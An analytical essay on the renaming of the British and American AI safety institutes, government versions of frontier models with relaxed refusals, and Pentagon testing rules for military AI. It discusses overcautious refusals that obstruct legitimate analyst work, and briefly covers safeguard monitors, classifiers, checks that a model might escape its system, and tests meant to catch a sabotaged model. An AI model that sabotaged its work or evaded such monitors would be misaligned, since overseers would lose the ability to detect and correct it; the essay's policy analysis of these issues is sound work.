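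Leicht had suggested another way for warnings to work, and it doesn't require a buyer to fall for a sales pitch. In March 2025, Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, argued that people kept predicting that the security services would take charge of AI, and that the predictions could bring this about. Once prominent people treat a shift as certain, others recast their own proposals in terms of security so as not to be left behind. Money and policy follow, and hardly anyone stops to ask whether the shift is a good idea. (Khlaaf and Myers West's "self-fulfilling prophecy" is a different one, in which badly tested weapons hand China the advantage that Americans feared.)

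He thought several groups had reasons to encourage the prediction. Developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could expect more work. Safety advocates had found that Republicans disliked regulating a commercial product but might accept strict rules for a strategic one. He also counted honest concern among the reasons. He saw little sign at the time that the shift had begun. Defence contracts for AI were a tiny part of the military budget, and when Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

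The Pentagon signed the frontier contracts within months, and by August 2026 Leicht had concluded that securitisation would happen because "the national security risks are very real". His change of mind could mean that the prediction fulfilled itself, or that the people who made it were right. His account of 2026 fits the second explanation better. He describes officials with little background in technology reacting to one incident after another, and says the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because small banks were worried about being hacked.

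## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. By June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from their names. According to the co-option argument, companies changed the meaning of "safety", which had referred to engineering checks. Comparing the institutes' remits before and after the renaming shows whether something similar happened in government.

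### Britain's remit

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute, he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for early evaluations: abilities that would help someone misuse a model, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The effects on society included biased outputs, harms to privacy and systemic discrimination.

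The paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. This definition is broad enough to include a mistranslated phone call that leads to an air strike. The institute's remit also covered systems built for one task, if they could do a lot of harm, so it could have examined a targeting tool.

The government never offered the kind of approval that a safety engineer works towards. The evaluations were not pass/fail tests and were not meant to designate any system as "safe". Developers would still decide whether to release their models.

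Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Under the new remit, set out in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office to study subjects such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.

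Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors with its R1 model the month before, though Kyle didn't name China.

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the new name as a better reflection of "the priorities they have always focussed on". This may accurately describe how the staff had spent their time, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had focused on security from the start. But it does not match the founding paper, which put bias and discrimination in one of the four areas. Kyle said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

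The British institute's remit still included loss of control. In his letter, Kyle cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said the country must not ignore this.

The meaning of "security" also changed. In 2023 the government had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, such as attempts to steal or disrupt them. By 2025 the word mostly referred to protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it. A defence official who sees that the AI Security Institute has tested a model could easily assume somebody has checked it for tampering.

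### The American remit

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the original American institute as an office created to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them. In 2024 the institute signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also tested a model with its British counterpart before the model was released.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical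 weapons. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in the adversaries' models.

Besides testing, the centre was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The same office therefore has to test the companies' products and defend those companies against foreign regulators, which is an odd combination if the tests are meant to be independent.

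The main subjects compare as follows:

| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological dangers, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Left to other programmes | Not listed |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Foreign models | Not singled out | Yes | Yes, especially adversaries' models |
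| Opposing foreign regulation | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Fitness for a particular military job | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, the standards agency that houses it, gives its remit on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The text is almost word for word the remit from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", which suggests that the new name is weak evidence of new work.

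### Vance's speech in Paris

The "hand-wringing" remark that Khlaaf and Myers West quote comes from JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said early on that his subject was "AI opportunity" and noted that an earlier summit had been named for AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) reported that later in the speech he said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but building would, "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities that can produce the chips".

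Vance mainly criticised regulation, particularly in Europe. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also said that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) included in an otherwise admiring opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. None of these remarks concerned testing military software.

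Kyle announced the British renaming three days after Vance's speech, and Fortune (2025) wrote that he had struck "a very similar note". Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's statement. But Kyle presumably hadn't arranged a joint team with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic in three days, so most of the plan must have predated the speech. The speech may still have influenced the name or the way he presented it. It is better evidence of motive in the American case, since Vance and Lutnick served in the same administration.

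### Why "safety" was easy to drop

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the AI industry had already separated "safety" from reliability. If they are right, the renamings followed from the companies' redefinition, because politicians could easily give up a word that no longer seemed to be about making systems work.

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), published in the law and national security publication *Lawfare*, offers a different explanation. Some Republicans believed that "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship on race and gender. Lutnick made a similar complaint in his announcement, saying that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He then made national security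 the standard for the new centre.

Kraus's explanation fits the changes to the institutes' remits better. Both governments kept testing whether AI models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Britain also kept its work on loss of control. The British government cut the work on bias, which had the least to do with catastrophe. If talk of catastrophe had discredited the word "safety", we would expect governments to have cut the work on catastrophe.

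Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that the work on dangerous capabilities survived because it interests security agencies. That is plausible, and it would support their claim that warnings of catastrophe give developers standing with those agencies. But if so, defining safety as the prevention of catastrophe helped the work keep government support, which makes it harder to blame that definition for Vance's contempt.

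The loss of the work on bias may also matter to the armed forces. A bias test can compare how well a model understands speakers of different dialects, which would be useful to an army unit that transcribes intercepted calls. The public objections, however, were about civilians. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

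Other observers disagreed about whether the new names mattered. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, read the American renaming as a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group ARI in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A stronger version of MacKenzie's view is that the new names protected the research, because politicians who distrusted "safety" would still fund "security" and "standards".

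### The institutes' work through 2026

The British institute continued its scientific work. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, which concerns loss of control more than crime. It has also found that the length of the hacking tasks frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and it tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its partnership with Microsoft covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and "societal resilience", so it still works on some questions about society.

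The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The centre's publications listed by NIST include work on the statistics of model testing, joint work with the British institute and assessments of several Chinese models. A draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its user is open for comment until February 2027.

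In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements between the centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had kept its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre's remit mentions leading only "unclassified" evaluations, but Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models in the new agreements will be tested in classified environments.

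This evidence supports the view that the research survived, but it can't show that the new names were the reason. The public has been able to see less of the American work. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). NIST has since published assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, so any ban did not cover every model.

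*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' networks. The White House didn't release the document or the measures that testers would use, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, but outsiders then have to trust the government about how demanding the tests are, much as they already trust developers about theirs.

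Budgets would be a better guide to priorities than names, but neither government gave a budget or staff figure when it announced the change. In 2023 Britain promised to maintain its institute's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. That promise does not show how the money was divided after the renaming.

In July 2026 the British government broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which also took over AI strategy and the job of getting the public sector to adopt AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute's mission, as stated on its government page, is to provide "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of crime or national security.

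### Work with defence agencies

There is no public record of either institute assessing a model for a particular military use. The British work with Dstl comes closest, but Kyle's letter describes it as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning knowledge that could serve peaceful or military ends. Such an assessment can show the Ministry of Defence whether a model could help an enemy make a chemical weapon, but not whether the same model reads coordinates correctly for an artillery officer.

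In the United States, the centre's remit includes developing and conducting evaluations with the Department of Defense. Its agreements also let evaluators from several agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Some of that work is classified, so an assessment of a military tool could exist without the public knowing. The published work closest to checking a product for a buyer is an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI for a federal service called USAi. The centre also works with defence suppliers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test from Scale AI, the contractor that had adapted Meta's Llama for planning military operations.

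The British institute, which Khlaaf and Myers West criticise for relying on capability evaluations, had from the beginning ruled out certifying models as safe. Neither "safety" nor "security" in its name ever implied system safety, and the renaming did not remove any existing military check. The American centre's published work gives no sign of such a check either.

The remaining danger is that a buyer will treat an evaluation as an approval. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of military AI, but warned against superficial scrutiny that gave models "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted independent evaluation of safety-critical uses, "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had announced the institute's new name in the same press release as its agreement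 with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate government unit handled that agreement, but Anthropic's models were among those the institute was supposed to test.

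## Government versions of models and relaxed refusals

Soldiers and intelligence analysts often use a different version of a frontier model from the one the public gets. The developer may run it on a network the government has approved for sensitive data, loosen the terms of use, or make the model less likely to refuse requests. Critics who complain of removed safeguards usually mean this last change, but some government versions may differ from the public one mainly in where they run.

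### ChatGPT Gov, Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil

*Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (OpenAI, January 2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that government agencies could run in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Hosting it themselves would make it easier for agencies to follow the government's security rules. It had much the same features as OpenAI's product for companies, and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies applied. OpenAI did not mention refusals in the announcement. It was still considering whether to offer the product in Azure's classified regions.

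Network approval mostly concerns who can access the data. It can stop a foreign spy from reading a model's summary of a report, but it doesn't make the summary more accurate.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* announced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Presumably an ordinary model may refuse because a secrecy marking can indicate a leaked document, whereas such markings are routine on a classified network. Anthropic also promised a better understanding of defence documents and of important languages and dialects, but gave no figures. Better language skills would help a unit that transcribes intercepted calls.

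Anthropic added that Claude Gov had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". An official could easily misread this, because the same tests can produce different results, and a model that answers more questions about weapons should score differently on any test that counts refusals. A developer's usual safety tests also do not measure how well a model summarises military documents.

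Anthropic later described the change more broadly, stating in its 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that Claude Gov was also less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. A developer can generally reduce refusals by training the model on more examples of the answers it wants and by adjusting the separate filters that block requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, applies to the company's general-access models. Anthropic acknowledges there that some specialised models "don't fully fit" it but doesn't name them, though Claude Gov is an obvious candidate.

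OpenAI has said less about how its government models behave. In June 2025 it offered "custom models for national security" on a limited basis, and xAI made a similar offer the following month. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that it became available at the end of August as ChatGPT Mil, alongside xAI's Grok for Government.

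| Version | Where it runs | Terms of use | What the developer has said about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | The agency's own Azure cloud | OpenAI's ordinary policies | Not mentioned at launch |
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, through partner companies | Fewer restrictions than for the public | Fewer for classified material, military operations and threat analysis |
| ChatGPT Mil | A separate environment for sensitive but unclassified work | "All lawful uses" | Safeguards in the model and the platform; refusals not mentioned |

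Officials have mostly described security testing of ChatGPT Mil. A former defence official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get into such a system or the model might get out. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want models on this platform used for combat.

### A request to summarise a captured weapons manual

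If an army captures the manual for an enemy rocket launcher, an analyst might ask a model to summarise it so that a commander knows how far away to camp. The result depends partly on the contract, partly on the model's training and partly on whether anyone has tested the model for this job, and people often confuse the three.

A contractual limit is a promise by the customer about how it will use the model. Anthropic's contractual exceptions of 2024 changed such limits. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so the analyst's request would probably have been within the rules. If it had broken them, the model might have answered anyway. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work is "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot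 enforce it technically and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

Because of its training, the public version of a model might refuse to help when given many pages about launching rockets. It usually can't distinguish an army analyst from someone who wants to attack a town, and a developer may reasonably prefer refusing the analyst to helping the attacker.

An assurance requirement means someone must show that the tool is good enough before analysts rely on it. Testers could have the model summarise manuals they already know and count the mistakes that would matter to a commander. The requirement might come from the contract, a military standard or the official who approves the tool.

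If the model refuses an analyst's request, the tool has failed and the analyst gets nothing. The request is a demand in the engineering sense, an event that calls on a safeguard to act, as when a gun's barrel swings towards the deckhouse. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court found no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or negligence.

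Now suppose the analyst has a government version, which answers that the launcher has a range of 12 kilometres. The manual gives that range for the standard rocket, but it also lists a longer rocket with a range of 20 kilometres, which the model left out. The commander camps 15 kilometres away, within range of the longer rocket. The developer removed the refusal, but the summary was still wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in its own complaint that models can "hallucinate", or confidently give incorrect information, so the analyst might have no warning.

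A rough calculation shows what the army gains and loses. Say analysts make 200 such requests. The public version refuses 60 of them, the government version refuses none, and both get 5% of their summaries wrong. (These numbers are invented.) Then

public version: 140 × 5% = 7 wrong summaries

government version: 200 × 5% = 10 wrong summaries.

The government version also produces 190 correct summaries instead of 133, which means 57 more correct summaries and 3 more incorrect ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what commanders do with the incorrect ones. The 5% error rate is least certain for the 60 requests that the public version refused, because it gave no answers to check. Those requests most need new tests.

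A contract can make up for missing assurance by forbidding a use that nobody has tested. One reason Anthropic gave for keeping Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare was that it had neither trained nor tested the model for that use. Refusals can work similarly if they stop people from using a model where it is unreliable. But developers usually train models to refuse requests about dangerous subjects, and a model may answer questions about rockets accurately yet be unreliable at reading a faded supply table.

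### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of a contract document in which the Pentagon appeared to ask OpenAI for models that hardly ever refuse. The document, P00003, was an expanded version of the June 2025 prototype agreement. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine what the Pentagon called "mission models" on national security problems. These were OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The released pages did not specify the problems or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

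The Intercept had grounds for treating this as the final text. Its Freedom of Information Act request had asked for executed contracts and excluded drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had also both signed a separate document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the text was the signed and executed version.

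Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. When The Intercept published, neither side had given it the full contract.

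OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had "never agreed" to such language and that the document appeared to be an earlier draft proposed by the department. He said OpenAI rejected the phrase and the department agreed to remove it. The Pentagon's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said only that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier contract that a later one replaced.

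The signatures show only that the two sides agreed on some text of P00003, which could have been a version without the phrase. The next amendment, which OpenAI signed on 27 February, covers work on the Pentagon's classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The executed version of P00003 would resolve most of the dispute.

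The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and the case is continuing. Readers may want to consider this, although The Intercept disclosed the lawsuit, and the lawyer who first confirmed the text was acting for the Pentagon.

If OpenAI's account is right, the proposal came from the Pentagon, so the phrase still shows what the department wanted. Asking for few refusals doesn't necessarily mean asking for few tests. The disputed clause included both few refusals and testing in the same piece of work, but the available text doesn't describe the tests.

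### Whether anything replaces the refusals

Khlaaf told The Intercept that minimal refusal was "likely referring to little or no safeguards on the model being used". Her reading goes further than the phrase, since a model that answers nearly everything can still be monitored and have a person check its work. She also repeated her objection to companies making decisions that belong to states, including which guardrails should constrain a military.

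Other critics worry about who controls the safeguards. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cited a report by The Information that Google had agreed in April 2026 to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). An expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) argued that contract terms appear to protect human rights more weakly than limits built into the model, especially because outsiders have difficulty monitoring security agencies.

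The developers' best reply starts from who is using the model. A public model has to be cautious because anybody might be asking. On a military network, the government has already vetted the users, and they have lawful reasons to read about rocket launchers, so a refusal prevents little misuse and obstructs a lot of work. OpenAI argues in its national security principles of July 2026 that accountable democratic governments should decide hard trade-offs over force and privacy. Instead of blanket refusals, it proposes a combination of safeguards, including contractual restrictions, specifications for model behaviour, and oversight. It says it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" its use.

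Vetting analysts addresses the worry about terrorists better than the worry about the government customer, because a government can still order its vetted staff to carry out unlawful surveillance. Other safeguards matter in that case, and the developers differ over them.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the February deal, said the company would not supply models with the "guardrails off". OpenAI would run its own safeguards in the cloud, including classifiers (software that sorts requests or answers by type), and keep security-cleared staff involved. The company accused other laboratories of reducing or removing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies.

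A rival made that accusation, but the court record partly supports it in Anthropic's case. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov keeps some protection from its training, so it would be too strong to say its safeguards were removed. But because Anthropic had so little technical control, it depended heavily on the wording of its contract, which helps explain why it fought so hard over the "any lawful use" term.

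OpenAI's own oversight is hard to check. The Intercept's companion article reports that the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the section's absence means little.

### Relaxed refusals and the fall in assurance

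Premise 4 of the co-option argument is that the military asked for less assurance about frontier models than about other defence systems. Fewer refusals in government versions of the models do not by themselves support this premise. An ordinary document-search program will open a weapons manual every time, and nobody thinks it is less well tested for that reason. Evaluating the premise requires comparing the tests that frontier models and other defence software must pass before analysts rely on them.

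According to the District Court, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real applications and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. They are closer to validation than the general capability scores that Khlaaf and Myers West complain about, and they count against any suggestion that the Pentagon simply took the developer's word. The evidence came from Anthropic, which wanted to show that the Pentagon could catch a sabotaged model, but the government did not rebut it. The court's description includes no pass mark, error rate or list of hazards, so it is unclear whether the tests were as demanding as those for other software.

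The passage OpenAI published from its February contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" for any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, in line with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. This clause would not cover a tool that summarises captured manuals, because the tool is neither kind of system, even though a wrong range in a summary could get soldiers killed. OpenAI's later principle that AI must be "reliable enough for the purpose" would cover the tool, but OpenAI gives no figure or method for judging reliability.

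Relaxing refusals creates more work for those who must provide assurance, because each kind of request a model newly answers is a new use to test. The Pentagon's testers may have written new questions for Claude Gov about rocket ranges and faded supply tables. If they instead reused questions written for a version that avoided weapons, then even though nobody cancelled a test, the testing provided less assurance about what analysts were doing with the model.

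## Procurement speed and the testing of commercial models

We can't tell whether the Pentagon asked for less assurance about frontier models than about other systems without knowing what it normally asks for, which depends on the system's job. Suppose an army headquarters wants three AI tools. The first drafts supply requests. The second reads surveillance reports and suggests buildings to strike, and an officer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The third controls a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without anyone approving the attack.

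### Rules for three military uses

The drone faces the strictest rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification and validation of the weapon's hardware and software, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and safety engineering under MIL-STD-882E. Senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

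The directive covers only weapon systems, so it is less clear whether it applies to the tool that suggests buildings. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that points out or ranks possible targets for its operator, so the directive's tests apply if the army builds the tool into such a weapon. They probably don't apply if the tool runs on an ordinary computer and an officer phones the list through to a gun crew, even though a mistake would do the same damage.

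The supply tool mainly needs security approval. On paper, the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing of safety, security and effectiveness within those uses. An assistant that three million people may ask almost anything has no such defined uses, so it is hard to see how a tester would show that it complies.

| Requirement | Drafts supply requests | Suggests buildings to an officer | Chooses and attacks vehicles |
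|---|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety engineering under MIL-STD-882E | If the contract cites it | If the contract cites it | Yes |
| Tests under Directive 3000.09 | No | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes |
| Senior review before development and use | No | No | Usually |

Another rule comes close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI, which examines how well a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including some misleading or faulty inputs. They assess the consequences of errors and whether users would notice them. They also have to consider changes after the system enters service, including model updates and drift in performance.

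The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it "mature", so the army has no detailed procedure for testing a language model that reads reports. General rules on software testing still apply, and slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, list a separate manual for them.

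CSIAC's slides also distinguish manuals, which state what a programme must do, from guidebooks, which explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is useful advice for engineers testing a system while they build it, but programmes are not required to follow it.

### What binds a prototype agreement

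The four frontier contracts of 2025 are prototype agreements, which exempts them from many procurement regulations but not from Directive 3000.09. The directive's testing rules apply however the military buys a weapon, and they cover prototypes that enter operational use, so the army couldn't avoid them by calling its drone an experiment and then using it in war. Tests and exercises are treated differently because the directive doesn't count them as fielding.

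MIL-STD-882E applies to a prototype agreement only if the agreement cites it. The AI testing manual excludes generative AI. Even if it didn't, it might not cover a prototype agreement, because it applies only to systems bought through the Pentagon's main acquisition system and a few others, such as missile defence. A frontier model that isn't part of a weapon is therefore subject only to security policy and whatever tests the two sides write into the agreement.

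DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, would not say whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. An official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping, and mentioned "risk management practices".

It makes sense to assess a prototype after paying for it, since the purpose of a prototype is to find out what works. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran CDAO's predecessor, accepted that, but it bothered him that the official had avoided the words "test and evaluation". He wanted the government to run its own tests, as well as see the companies' results, before anyone used the models operationally. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that such testing usually takes much longer than the awards had taken.

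Ordinary weapons programmes can also blur the line between experiment and use. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The audit raised the concern that the armed services were "potentially" using rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. In February 2026 the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track known as the middle tier of acquisition. The frontier agreements use a different legal instrument, but managers under time pressure have much the same reason to prefer it.

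### Task Force Lima and the testing office

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study what generative AI could do for the military and what could go wrong. In December 2024, the same week the testing manual came into force, it closed the task force and created the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, with about $100 million for pilot projects in areas such as planning, logistics and intelligence. The department was telling its testers it had no mature procedure for generative AI while funding another team to put generative AI into use faster. Both decisions came under President Biden.

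The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the manual, then lost most of its staff. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. It checks that the armed services test their weapons realistically and reports to Congress on the results. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30.

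Sources disagree about how many people it had before. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, including military personnel, while the senators' letter gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The office also lost between 100 and 200 contractors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The most detailed count, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), shows that some of the civilian posts came back:

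| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had about half its earlier posts. The cyber team had almost completely recovered, but the land warfare team had barely recovered. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, which GAO attributed to several factors. According to the audit passages in the senators' letter, some of the remaining staff had to cover kinds of warfare they didn't know well, and they lacked access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that weapons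 would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

This is strong evidence that independent oversight of weapons testing declined, but weaker evidence about frontier models, because the office mainly oversees large weapons programmes and there is no public sign that it was overseeing the frontier prototypes. The cuts may matter more for future oversight of generative AI, since the office lost two-thirds of its civilian posts less than six months after promising to extend its manual to generative AI once the methods were ready.

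### The January 2026 directive and GenAI.mil

In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for speeding up the military's adoption of AI. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he wanted the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. He asked the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Officials may apply the strategy carefully, but he would clearly rather they err on the side of speed.

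The most visible product of this policy is GenAI.mil, a platform where troops and civilian staff can use commercial models for sensitive but unclassified work. In the summer of 2025, Pentagon policy still barred staff from using such models at work, according to DefenseScoop. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Two months later it had more than a million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the total had reached almost 1.7 million by July 2026.

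ChatGPT took longer to reach the platform. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT, calling this a "direct execution" of the January strategy in a statement quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. In June, OpenAI expected a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Users got it on 31 August, after months of security testing. xAI's Grok arrived the same day, more than eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement to add it.

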